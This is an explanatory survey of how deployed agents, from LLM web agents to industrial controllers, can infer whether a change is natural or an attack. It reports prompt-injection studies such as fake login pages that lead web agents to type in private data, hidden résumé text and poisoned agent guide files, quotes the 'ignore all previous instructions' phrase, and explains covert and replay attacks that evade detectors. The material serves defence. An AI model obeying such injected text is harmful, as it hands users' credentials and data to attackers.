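# Telling engineered changes from natural ones: how a deployed agent can infer the cause of a change and choose its response

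## What counts as a natural or an engineered change

In computer science, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions toward a goal. Its surroundings keep changing after it is deployed. Sensors wear out, customers pick up new habits, and websites get new layouts. Many of these changes have nothing to do with the agent, but sometimes a person makes one to affect it. Control engineers, fraud analysts and developers of web-browsing assistants have had to ask how an agent might tell these two kinds of change apart, and whether it needs to.

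A shopping agent is a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser for its user. Suppose one orders coffee from the same shop every month, and this month, for the first time, the site requires a login before payment.

The change may be due to chance. The agent's session may have expired, or a server fault may have erased the record of its sign-in, without anyone deciding that this should happen today.

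The change may also come from people who were pursuing their own aims and not thinking about the agent. The shop may have moved to a new account system, or its designers may be testing a second version of the checkout on half of their visitors (an A/B test). The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists A/B tests, pop-ups, translated pages and slow connections among the harmless variations that can be enough to disrupt a browser agent.

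The operator (the company that runs the agent) may also have caused the change, for example by moving the agent to an account with stricter sign-in rules or by putting up a staged login page to see how the agent behaves.

Or it is an attack. The page is a copy of the shop's, and a thief collects whatever the agent types into it.

Agents cope badly with both the harmless causes and the hostile one. In *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) sorted the barriers that stop web agents into nine families, including dead links, login walls and expired sessions, human-verification checks, rules against bots, and server outages. They tested thirteen language models, which on a simulated web completed an average of 89.4% of tasks without barriers and 43.7% with them. The agents rarely turned to the user, even when only the user could lift the barrier, for instance by supplying a password.

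In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the hostile case. They placed false login requests on copies of 80 real web pages, including shops, and gave web agents 1,175 ordinary tasks to do there. The requests were a form of prompt injection, which is text planted in what a language model reads to make it follow an attacker instead of its user. Averaged over four models, the agents followed the false login in 93% of runs and typed in private data in 86%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact rates may no longer hold. The difficulty does not depend on the model. Guo and colleagues point out that a login is both a routine gateway and a security boundary, and the agent has to judge from an untrusted page whether the task requires one.

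*WAREX* (2025), a test suite that adds faults to existing benchmarks for web agents, includes both harmless and hostile disturbances. The agents struggled with ordinary network errors, and even the best agent clicked a malicious pop-up 87% of the time.

### Terms

A natural change is one that nobody made in order to affect the agent. The expired session is natural, and so is the redesigned checkout, which was deliberate but made without the agent in mind. An engineered change is one that someone made in order to affect the agent. It need not be hostile, so the operator's staged page counts as well as the thief's copy. A check that a shop adds to keep automated visitors out is harder to classify, because it is meant to affect agents, including this one, but only to guard the shop's own site. Liu and colleagues count it as a violation when an agent solves such a check on the user's behalf.

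An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, such as "when the basket is complete, go to the checkout". The usual model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function R and a starting state. At each step the agent observes the current state s, takes an action a, receives the reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state with probabilities given by T(s, a). For the shopping agent, the states are pages, the actions are clicks and keystrokes, and the reward comes with the order confirmation. The new login changes T, because clicking "pay" used to lead to a receipt and now leads to a form. An ordinary MDP keeps T fixed, so it cannot represent someone who alters T after studying the agent's habits.

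A distribution shift is a difference between the data that went into building an agent and the data it now receives, as when an agent trained on last year's shop pages meets this year's. A shift that unfolds over time goes by the name of concept drift. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define it as a change in the joint probability of the inputs X and the quantity y that a model has to predict:

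Pₜ(X, y) ≠ Pₜ₊₁(X, y)

Let X be the page and y the right action to take on it. Since P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X), the joint distribution can change through either factor. If more shops begin to ask for logins, P(X) changes, but the right way to handle a login stays the same. If thieves begin to copy login pages, P(y | X) changes too, and a page that looks identical may now call for a different action. The definition applies regardless of who caused the change.

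An adversary is a party that chooses the change to serve its own ends or to make the agent do worse, like the thief with the copied shop. An oblivious adversary fixes its moves in advance, as when the thief puts up one page and leaves it alone. A reactive adversary bases its later moves on what the agent does, as when the agent closes the login box and the thief tries something else.

The formal version of this distinction comes from online learning, the study of repeated choice with feedback. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write the loss in round t as a function fₜ of every action the player has taken so far. The adversary is oblivious if, for any two histories,

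fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) = fₜ(x′₁, …, x′ₜ₋₁, xₜ)

so that only the current action counts. Without that restriction the adversary is reactive (their own word is "adaptive"). Malice plays no part in the formula. A fixed cost for switching from one action to another also makes today's loss depend on yesterday's action, and Arora and colleagues count it as an adversary with a memory of one round, although there may be nobody behind it.

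### Three questions

The new login raises three questions that are easy to run together. Has anything changed? What caused the change? What should the agent do?

Research on drift tends to go straight from the change to the response without identifying the cause. Lu and colleagues divide the field into detection (whether drift has occurred), understanding (when, how and where) and adaptation (how to react), and none of these covers why the drift occurred. The Drift Detection Method, one of the most cited detectors, tracks a model's error rate as data come in. If the rate climbs to a warning level, the method starts training a replacement model, which takes over if the rate climbs further to the drift level. The statistics guard against noise, meaning extra errors due to chance, but they cannot distinguish a change in customers' tastes from a campaign by fraudsters, since either one raises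 the error rate.

Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, takes the same approach with agents that act. In one test world, a yellow key opens a door until, without notice, only a blue key does. In another, deadly lava becomes safe to walk on. The agent discovers the change only by encountering it, and Balloch measures how well and how fast it relearns. Ignoring the cause does no harm in these tests, because the blue key will keep working whatever the agent does next. But it can do great harm when the change is bait, as when an agent adapts to the thief's page by learning that the shop now requires a login, which is what the thief wanted it to learn.

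Knowing the cause of a change does not always alter the response. An expired session and a new account system are different causes, but if the page is genuine, the agent can handle both by signing in, provided the user has given it the means. The agent also needs more than a close look at the page to infer the cause, because the answer depends heavily on how often attacks occur among all the cases it meets (the base rate).

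### The friend-or-foe environment

Leike and colleagues built a set of gridworlds, simple boards on which an agent moves from cell to cell. In one of them, the cause matters a great deal. The agent starts in one of three rooms, each with two boxes, only one of which holds a reward.

In the green room, a friend, which is a short piece of code, estimates the agent's next choice from its past choices, giving more weight to recent ones, and puts the reward in the box the agent will probably open. In the red room, a foe makes the same kind of estimate but puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to open. In the white room, the placement is random.

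The best policy is different in each. With the friend, the agent should pick either box and stick to it, so that the friend's predictions come true. In the white room, it should try both boxes, find out which pays more often, and then keep to that one. Against the foe, it has to choose at random, giving each box equal probability. If the agent opens the left box with probability p and the foe has learned p, the foe puts the reward in the box the agent is less likely to open, so the agent wins with probability min(p, 1 − p). This is never more than 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only when p = 1/2.

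The table gives the chance of finding the reward under two simple policies after the friend or the foe has learned the agent's habits.

| Room | Always the same box | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Green (friend) | 1 | 1/2 |
| White (random) | q, if that box holds the reward with probability q | 1/2 |
| Red (foe) | 0 | 1/2 |

Tossing a coin protects the agent from the foe, but with the friend the agent wins only half of what it could have. An agent with a memory might do better than 1/2 against this foe by working out how the foe makes its estimates. The 2017 agents had no such memory, and Leike and colleagues compared them with the best stationary policy, one whose probabilities stay the same over time.

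Two members of the same team later turned the three rooms into a continuous scale. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, start from a baseline Q(z), the probability that an indifferent environment puts the reward in place z. An environment that reacts to the agent shifts this to

P(z) ∝ Q(z) · exp(β · U(z))

where U(z) is the agent's expected payoff if the reward is at z. A positive β gives a friend, a negative β a foe and zero an indifferent environment, and the size of β sets how strongly the environment can react. Their example has two arms to pull, with baseline probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that tosses a fair coin wins half the time at every value of β, because its choices give the environment nothing to work with. An agent that pulls each arm equally often but in a predictable order also wins half the time when β is zero. By the formula its winnings rise to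 about 0.72 per round with a friend (β = 1) and fall to about 0.28 with a foe (β = −1) and 0.13 with a stronger one (β = −2).

This definition has a gap because it depends only on reaction. A fake login page that stays the same whatever the visitor does would count as indifferent, unless the thief had designed it using knowledge of how such agents behave.

Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both did well with the friend, and Rainbow did well in the white room on most runs, but their results differed in the foe's red room. Rainbow learns a value for each action and takes the highest-valued one, except for a share of random moves it makes to explore. In the red room, it learned to walk upward into a wall and wait for a random move to push it left or right, so its exploration randomised its choice. This worked reasonably well until the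 training schedule had cut the share of random moves from 100% to 1%, leaving an almost deterministic policy that did poorly. A2C, which learns action probabilities directly, settled on a randomised policy and came close to the optimum in all three rooms.

These results are dated, because both algorithms used small networks that learned each grid from scratch, whereas the shopping agent runs on a language model that has never trained on its task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into text versions of the same worlds without training them or explaining the rules. In the friend-or-foe environment, where the maximum score is about 40, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 38.4, GPT-5-mini 32.5, Qwen3-235B-Instruct 27.7 and GPT-4.1-mini 22.3. Each score covers all three rooms together, so the scores don't show whether any model recognised the foe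 or randomised against it.

The same suite includes a natural change, in which the safe path across a lava lake moves by one cell between training and test. In 2017 Rainbow and A2C averaged −72.5 and −78.5 after the move. The four language models also scored below zero, between −6.5 and −54.7. These scores don't show that the language models handle harmless change worse than a foe, because the models had never trained on the original layout and so faced no change. Çağatan and Zhao say GPT-5-mini failed because it did not reliably track its own position on the grid.

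The friend-or-foe rooms also don't test whether an agent can tell which room it is in. Leike and colleagues trained on each room separately, so an agent only had to learn how to behave there. The shopping agent has to work out for itself why its login page changed. Can an agent infer from what it observes whether a change is natural or engineered, and should its response depend on the answer?

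## Weighing chance against an adversary

An agent can judge the cause of a change by weighing two quantities. One is the base rate of attacks. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be under an attack than under a harmless cause. Bayes' rule multiplies them:

P(A | E) / P(N | E) = [P(A) / P(N)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | N)]

A stands for an attack, N for any harmless cause (here including an operator's test), and E for the evidence. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which follow from the base rate, and the second is the likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 to 4 correspond to a probability of 1/5.

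Suppose thieves are behind 1 in 1,000 of the unexpected login pages the shopping agent meets. A detector flags 95% of the thieves' pages and 2% of the harmless ones (its false alarm rate). The prior odds are 1 to 999, and the likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.95/0.02 = 47.5. After a flag the odds are 47.5 to 999, so the probability that a flagged page is a thief's is about 4.5%.

Among 100,000 login pages, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 harmless pages, or 1,998. Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged pages are therefore attacks. An unflagged page is very probably safe, since only 5 of the 97,907 unflagged pages are attacks.

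A much better detector can have the same problem if attacks are rare enough. Researchers at Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, searched 584,107 files that websites publish as guides for language models (*A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive*, 2026). They read the ten files that matched their strictest test for prompt injection and judged four to be genuine. Two of the false alarms came from an engineer's blog about how language models work. Most of the alarms were false even though the test raised a false alarm on only about 1 file in 97,000.

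### Adding up evidence

Evidence often arrives piece by piece. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a running sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + …

where LR₁ is the likelihood ratio of the first piece of evidence, and so on. The agent keeps looking until the sum crosses an upper threshold, where it treats the case as an attack, or a lower one, where it treats the case as harmless. Abraham Wald worked out the theory of such sequential tests in the 1940s.

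In the login example, the sum starts at log(1/999), or −6.9 in natural logarithms. A flag adds 3.9 and a pass subtracts 3.0. Flags from two independent detectors of the same quality would raise the probability of an attack to 69%, and a third would raise it to 99%. But running one detector three times on the same page adds nothing after the first run, because each ratio has to measure what the new evidence adds to the evidence already counted.

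Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, combined two detectors to find text that job applicants had hidden in their résumés. The first searches for tiny or camouflaged type and uses a language model to judge whether it is deliberate. The second compares the page as a person would see it with the text a machine extracts. Manual checks confirmed all 100 sampled résumés that both detectors had flagged, compared with 60% of those flagged only by the first and 48% of those flagged only by the second.

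A related sum can detect that something has changed. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, use a method called CUSUM. Let p₀ be the probabilities of what the agent observes before the change and p₁ the probabilities after it. At each step t the method computes

Lₜ = log(p₁ / p₀) for the latest observation

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Lₜ)

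and raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold h. The floor at zero is there because nobody knows when the change will come. Without it, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total, which the evidence of a change would first have to cancel.

Setting h = |log α| keeps the false alarm rate at or below α, here meaning that false alarms come on average no more often than once every 1/α steps. Lowering α delays detection. For small α, the worst expected delay is roughly |log α| divided by the average of Lₜ after the change. With α = 0.001 and an average of 0.5 per step, detection takes about 14 steps. If the change is subtler and the average is 0.05, it takes about 138.

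Like the Drift Detection Method, CUSUM does not distinguish attacks from accidents, however high the threshold, because it only compares conditions before and after a change. Alegre and colleagues intend their algorithm for changes as different as random wind and robot malfunctions. They assume that new conditions are drawn at random from some unknown distribution, which rules out someone choosing them deliberately.

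To judge why something changed, the agent has to compare two possible causes that would both produce the change. A redesigned checkout would show a new login, and so would a thief's copy. The new login therefore has a likelihood ratio of about one, meaning it favors neither explanation, even if the agent is certain that the login is new. Detecting the change can still raise the probability of an attack, because it rules out the possibility that nothing happened.

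### The threshold for acting

Whether 4.5% is enough to act on depends on the costs. Let p be the probability of an attack, C the cost of blocking a harmless page and L the loss from letting an attack through. Assume that the right decision costs nothing in either case. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and carrying on has an expected cost of pL, so the agent should block when

pL > (1 − p)C, that is, when p > C / (C + L)

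With C = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The probability that the flagged login is an attack is above this threshold, so the agent should block it, even though a harmless cause is 21 times as likely. Over 100,000 logins, blocking every flagged one gives a total loss of 2,498, with 1,998 from needless blocks and 500 from the five missed attacks. Allowing every login gives a loss of 10,000, and blocking every login gives a loss of 99,900.

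L also depends on how easily the agent falls for an attack. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, asked 13 language models to summarise real web pages that contained injections. The closed-source models followed the injected text in 0.6% of trials. If a successful attack causes a loss of 100, an agent this resistant loses 0.6 on average per attack it lets through, and its threshold rises to about 62%. The false login requests that Guo and colleagues planted worked in 93% of runs, which puts the threshold back at about 1%. The two tests used different tasks as well as different models, and summarising a page gives an injection fewer opportunities than operating a browser does, so an agent's resistance in one task is a poor guide to its threshold in another.

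### When the adversary chooses the evidence

The agent can estimate P(E | N) from experience, by recording how often genuine shops show a page like this one. P(E | A) is harder to estimate because an adversary chooses what the evidence will be, so the evidence doesn't follow a fixed distribution.

The 95% in the example is the share of past attacks that the detector caught. A thief with access to the detector can test pages against it and publish only those that pass. If the detector then catches 40% of attacks, the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 47.5 to 20, and the probability of an attack after a flag falls from 4.5% to 2%. If it catches only 2%, the same share as it flags among harmless pages, the ratio is one, and the probability of an attack stays at the base rate of 0.1% whether the page is flagged or passes.

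There is an opposite mistake, which is to let the idea of an adversary explain too much. Suppose the agent asks how probable this exact page would be if someone had wanted it to see this exact page. The answer is 1. Under a harmless cause, any particular page in all its detail is extremely improbable, so the ratio comes out enormous for every page on the web. The remedy is to list the kinds of attack in advance, give each a weight w, and average over them:

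P(E | A) = w₁ P(E | attack 1) + w₂ P(E | attack 2) + …

The weights add up to one, so a very specific attack can have only a small weight. The average is still only as good as the list, because an adversary who knows the list can choose an attack that isn't on it.

So far, many injection writers seem not to adapt at all. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates, mostly variants of "ignore all previous instructions", accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed. But their search began from 3,963 known phrases, so it was bound to find conventional wording and would have missed anything more inventive.

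Over 90% of the passages hidden in the résumés contained no instructions, only extra skills or job experience. Any résumé might contain similar wording, so the wording has a likelihood ratio close to one. To detect these passages, the agent needs to check for white or microscopic type.

Evidence is worth more when the adversary cannot alter it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on tests in which the security company Zscaler showed 26 language models a real scam site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two of the models judged the fake site legitimate when they had no trusted reference to compare it with. None did when Zscaler supplied the genuine DeBank site, which the scammers could not alter.

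### Measured base rates

The less an agent can trust the evidence, the more its answer depends on the prior odds. Until 2026, there was little to base those odds on for language-model agents.

Khodayari and colleagues made the broadest measurement, searching 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 Common Crawl archive. They found 27,860 matches with known injection phrases and confirmed 12,075 of them as instructions to an AI system. The rest came from sources such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The confirmed cases were on 9,676 pages (about 8 per million) and on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or site server names (about 11 per million).

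*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) provides newer data on one channel, the lines that a server sends along with a page and that browsers do not display. Andrews, who works for the security company Signals Corps, examined the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 crawl and found 7,959 sites that addressed AI systems in them. Nearly all of these sites pointed agents to another resource, such as a guide file. Thirty sent injection attempts, 22 of which were pranks.

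Most injections are not attacks like the one in the login example. Khodayari and colleagues expanded their collection to 15,387 injections by adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. Some injections have more than one purpose. About 8,900 are meant to disrupt the reader, typically with demands for random numbers or nonsense. About 4,100 are meant to protect personal data or copyright, and about 3,100 are traps to make a bot reveal itself. Only 13, on ten pages, are meant to extract secrets. Even if all ten pages came from the 1.2 billion in the crawl, that would be one page in 120 million.

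The base rate and the loss in the threshold formula therefore have to refer to the same event. Combining the rate for all injections with the loss from a stolen card would be a mistake, because most of those injections would cause the user little or no loss.

### From the web's rate to the agent's own

A rate per page also differs from a rate per task. If the rate is 8 injections per million pages, an agent that reads 100 randomly chosen pages for one task has a chance of about 1 in 1,240 of meeting at least one. But agents do not read pages at random. The relevant rate for an agent weights each page by the probability that it will read that page, and attackers work to raise that probability.

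In both campaigns that Zscaler documented, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results, according to Mascellino. One page posed as the documentation of a software library and told coding agents to pay for a licence key to fix an error. Such a page barely affects the web-wide rate of malicious pages, but an agent that searches for that library may find it near the top. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues observe that systems rarely retrieve ordinary injected text in answer to natural queries, but that an attacker can add a fragment designed to get it retrieved.

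Crawls also miss places where agents work, including most pages behind a login and most social media, and a site can show a crawler one page and an agent another. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, which is the first step towards serving agents different content. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for these reasons and because their search would miss images, disguised text and most languages other than English.

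The web-wide rate can be too high as well. The same study found fewer injections on the 10,000 most popular domains, and comparatively few on banking and air travel sites. An agent that stays on large, well-run sites probably faces fewer injections than average.

An agent can therefore adjust its prior for motive, opportunity and timing, as a detective would.

Researchers at Google point out in *AI threats in the wild* (2026) that attackers weigh costs against benefits. A job applicant has an obvious motive to influence the software that screens résumés, and hiding a line of text costs nothing. Zhang and colleagues flagged 2,030 of 196,682 résumés, or about 1%. By the shares they report, about 140 of those contained explicit instructions, which are all that the web study counted. That is 0.07% of all the résumés, nearly 90 times the rate for web pages.

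Their 1% figure is uncertain. They estimate that about 14% of these flags were mistaken. They also found no hidden text in 100 résumés that both detectors had passed, but with a sample that small, up to about 3% of the passed résumés could still contain it, which would be more résumés than they flagged. Industry figures also vary. The Independent reports that the hiring platform Greenhouse estimates the rate at 1% of applications, and that the staffing company ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with its AI system.

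The table applies the imaginary login detector (95% caught, 2% false alarms) at each of these base rates.

| Setting | Base rate | Probability of an attack after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Khodayari and colleagues) | 8 per million | 0.04% |
| Résumés, explicit instructions only (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.07% | 3% |
| The login example | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| Résumés, all hidden text (Zhang and colleagues) | 1% | 32% |
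| Résumés at ManpowerGroup (The Independent) | 10% | 84% |

With C = 1 and L = 100, a flag justifies a block in every row but the first.

**Opportunity.** The agent can ask who was able to make the change. Khodayari and colleagues traced 81% of the injections in the crawl to the site's own operator, 18% to contributed material such as job advertisements, and 2% to users' comments, which strangers can post.

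Attackers can exploit innocent mistakes. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a scan of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies. On 120 sites, files written for AI agents pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and put harmless test packages there. Within an hour, a machine that had run one of the packages contacted their server. Nobody had made the mistakes in order to affect an agent, but any attacker could have claimed the same names. An agent that finds a once-dead link working again should therefore consider an attack more likely than it would for an ordinary new page.

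Base rates change, so an old figure may mislead. In the longer-running of Zhang and colleagues' two collections, the share of résumés flagged was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Google's researchers found that malicious injections in the web archive increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

The timing of a single change can also be informative. Suppose a shop changes its login once a year, on no particular date, and this year's change falls on the day the user gives the agent a payment card. The chance of that is 1/365. If a thief who knew about the card would act that day with probability 1/2, the coincidence has a likelihood ratio of about 180 in favor of a thief. But it is no evidence of a thief if no thief could have known about the card. The ratio also falls below 10 if the agent would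 have found a change on any of 20 other days that year just as notable.

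## Reading the form of a change in control systems

Physical laws limit how a heated tank or an aircraft can change from one moment to the next, whereas a thief can make a login page look like almost anything. Control engineers build these physical laws into a model, compare its predictions with sensor readings, and use the size and direction of any mismatch as evidence of what went wrong.

The machinery under control is called the plant. Sensors measure it, and actuators, such as heaters and valves, act on it. A computer called the controller reads the sensors and sends commands to the actuators, often over a network. Here a fault is a natural change, such as a worn heater or a drifting sensor, and an attack is an engineered change, in which someone alters the messages between controller and plant.

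### From residual to alarm

The gap between what the model predicted and what the sensors report is called the residual. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, compute it with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the plant's state and corrects it with every reading:

rₖ = yₖ − C x̂ₖ

x̂ₖ₊₁ = F x̂ₖ + G uₖ + L rₖ

At step k, x̂ₖ is the estimated state, yₖ the sensor readings, uₖ the command and rₖ the residual. The matrix C converts a state into the sensor readings expected from it. F describes how the state evolves by itself, G describes how commands change it, and L sets how strongly the residual corrects the estimate.

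Noise keeps the residual from ever being exactly zero. The chi-squared test condenses the residuals of all the sensors into one number:

zₖ = rₖᵀ Σ⁻¹ rₖ

Σ is the covariance matrix of the residuals in normal operation, which describes how much each one usually varies and how they vary together. If the residuals vary independently, z is the sum of their squares, with each residual measured in standard deviations. Suppose a tank's temperature is 0.9 degrees above the prediction and its water level is 2 cm above, and the standard deviations of these residuals are 0.3 degrees and 2 cm. The residuals are then 3 and 1 standard deviations, so z = 3² + 1² = 10.

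When nothing is wrong and the noise is Gaussian, z follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of sensors, m. The engineer chooses a false alarm rate and gets the threshold from that distribution. For two sensors, a threshold of 4.60 gives false alarms on 10% of readings and a threshold of 9.21 on 1%, so the tank's value of 10 raises an alarm at either setting. With one reading per second, even the 1% rate means a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

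This test looks at one moment at a time, so it can miss a small error that persists. A cumulative sum can catch it, but the CUSUM method described earlier needs p₁, the probabilities of what the agent observes after the change. Murguia and Ruths point out that nobody knows these for an attack, because the attacker can produce any sequence at all. They add up z instead:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + zₖ − b)

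The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold τ, and the sum then restarts from zero. The constant b must be larger than m, or ordinary noise will eventually push the sum over any threshold.

Murguia and Ruths set both tests to a false alarm rate of 2% for a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors. The chi-squared test had a threshold of 9.83. The cumulative sum subtracted b = 6 at each step and had a threshold of τ = 4.1. If a fault held z at 7, the chi-squared test would never raise an alarm, but the cumulative sum would grow by 1 per step and cross its threshold on the fifth step.

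Neither test gives the cause. In the model that Murguia and Ruths use, the readings that reach the controller are

yₖ = C xₖ + noise + δₖ

where δ stands for a sensor fault or an attack alike, and the tests only ask whether it is there. A thermometer that reads 0.9 degrees too high because of corrosion produces the same residual as one whose signal an attacker has raised by 0.9 degrees. The alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of about one between the two causes.

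Robust control can keep a plant stable under a range of disturbances, but operators still need to know the cause of a disturbance to decide what to repair. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* that operators who mistake an attack for a fault often respond ineffectively and leave the system more vulnerable. They might, for example, replace a thermometer while an intruder still has access to the network.

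### The directions of faults and attacks

The alarm depends only on how large the mismatch is. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, also use its direction. They describe the plant by

ẋ = A x + B u + η

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, u the command, and η an unknown input that is zero when all is well. A fault of size f adds η = E f. An attacker who adds a to the command adds η = B a.

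The matrix B reflects where the actuators are and what they do, so an attacker who can change only commands can push the plant only in ways its actuators allow. E lists the ways the plant's parts push it when they fail. Engineers can get E from a failure mode and effects analysis, a systematic review of how each part can break and what would follow.

The method first estimates η. It runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and adds a correction of constant strength that always points from the copy's state towards the measured one. If the correction is strong enough, the copy's state matches the plant's within a finite time and continues to match it. From then on, the correction's average equals η, the input that the model lacks. Smoothing out the correction's rapid switching gives the estimate η̂.

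The method then compares two distances:

M(η̂) = (distance from η̂ to the nearest possible attack) − (distance from η̂ to the nearest possible fault)

A positive M indicates a fault and a negative M an attack. If M is zero, the method cannot tell them apart.

In Roy and Dey's example the state has two components, with B = (3, 2) and E = (2, 5). The possible attacks form a line through the origin in the direction (3, 2), and the possible faults form another in the direction (2, 5). The distance from a point (p, q) to a line in the direction (c, d) is |pd − qc| / √(c² + d²). Suppose the estimate is η̂ = (4, 9). Then

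distance to the attack line = |4 × 2 − 9 × 3| / √13 = 5.27

distance to the fault line = |4 × 5 − 9 × 2| / √29 = 0.37

M = 5.27 − 0.37 = 4.90

The method concludes that this is a fault. The estimate is close to (4, 10), the effect of a fault of size 2.

The method tolerates larger errors when the angle between the lines is wider. Here the angle is about 34 degrees, so an error would have to be about 30% as large as the true input to reverse the conclusion. If the lines were 5 degrees apart, an error of about 4% would be enough.

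Roy and Dey simulated one slowly growing fault and one attack, and M settled on the correct sign in both. In the fault run, M had the wrong sign for the first 0.2 seconds, before the estimate had converged. Two simulated runs are weak evidence of how well the method would work in a real plant, and Ahsan and colleagues consider real signal noise the main weakness of methods based on physical laws.

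The method also makes strong assumptions, including that a fault and an attack never happen at the same time. In the example, a fault of size 1 and an attack of size 1 together give η = (5, 7) and M = 1.0, so the method would report the fault and miss the attack.

Engineers must also know every direction in which a fault can push the system. If an unlisted fault affected only the first component, say η = (5, 0), M would be −1.9, and the method would wrongly report an attack. Finally, the sensors must measure the whole state and their readings must be genuine, because an attacker who could also falsify the readings might hide the attack.

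Some attacks can mimic a fault even when all of this holds. Roy and Dey give the formula a* = B†E f, where B† is a generalised inverse of B, for the attack whose effect is closest to that of a fault of size f. The imitation is exact only if B and E share a direction, which they don't in the example. There, the best imitation of a fault of size 1 is an attack of size 1.23, which pushes the plant by (3.7, 2.5) instead of (2, 5), and M = −2.5 exposes it. But if the attacker also controlled a second actuator that pushed in another direction, the two together could produce any input in the plane and so copy every fault exactly.

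With some faults, the attacker does not need a second actuator. A heater that delivers less power than the controller asked for affects a tank in the same way as an attacker who lowers the command on its way to the heater. E and B then point in the same direction, and M is always zero.

### Detectors at both ends

The weak heater and the lowered command do differ in the command that reaches the heater, but only someone at the plant's end of the network can see that. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a detector at each end.

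The controller-side detector, the usual kind, predicts the readings from the commands the controller sent. The plant-side detector contains a copy of the controller, which it uses with the true readings to predict the command the controller should send. It then compares this prediction with the command that arrives. Each detector applies a chi-squared test to its residual.

A fault makes the readings abnormal, but the controller still responds to them by its usual rule, so only the controller-side detector raises an alarm. In a covert attack, the attacker changes the commands and subtracts the effect of that change from the readings, so the controller receives the readings of a healthy plant. *A Data-Driven Approach To Preserve Safety and Reference Tracking* (2024) notes that no method that works only at the controller's end can detect this. At the plant, however, the commands no longer fit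 the true readings, so the plant-side detector raises an alarm. If both detectors raise alarms, Xue and colleagues conclude that there is both a fault and an attack.

For example, suppose a tank's temperature settles at 20 + 4u degrees when its heater receives a command of u kilowatts. To hold the tank at 60 degrees, the controller sends 10 kW, plus half a kilowatt for every degree the reading is below 60, or minus half a kilowatt for every degree above. The weak heater delivers 1.5 kW less than it should. In the covert attack, the attacker adds 3 kW to the command and takes 12 degrees off the reading. In the replay attack, the attacker adds the same 3 kW but plays back old readings of 60 degrees.

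| Case | True temperature | Reading received | Command sent | Command received | Controller-side residual | Plant-side residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak heater | 58 | 58 | 11 | 11 | −6 | 0 |
| Covert attack | 72 | 60 | 10 | 13 | 0 | 9 |
| Covert attack and weak heater | 70 | 58 | 11 | 14 | −6 | 9 |
| Replay attack and weak heater | 66 | 60 | 10 | 13 | 0 | 6 |
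| Command lowered by 1.5 kW | 58 | 58 | 11 | 9.5 | −6 | −1.5 |
| Faked fault | 60 | 58 | 11 | 10 | −6 | 0 |

An attacker who adds a constant amount to each signal cannot keep both detectors quiet. For every kilowatt added to the command, the attacker has to lower the reading by 4 degrees to keep the detector at the controller quiet, but raise it by 2 degrees to keep the one at the plant quiet. Xue and colleagues prove that, in general, no additive attack satisfies both conditions.

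Xue and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated drone with noise. The covert attack set off only the plant-side detector, the fault set off only the controller-side detector, and the two together set off both. The replay attack also set off the plant-side detector, but it hid a simultaneous fault, as in the table, because the replayed readings came from a healthy plant. They suggest adding an active method for such cases, and one option is to put secret test signals into the controls. They also retuned the controller to make attacks easier to detect at the plant, which worked for both the drone and a simulated electrical circuit.

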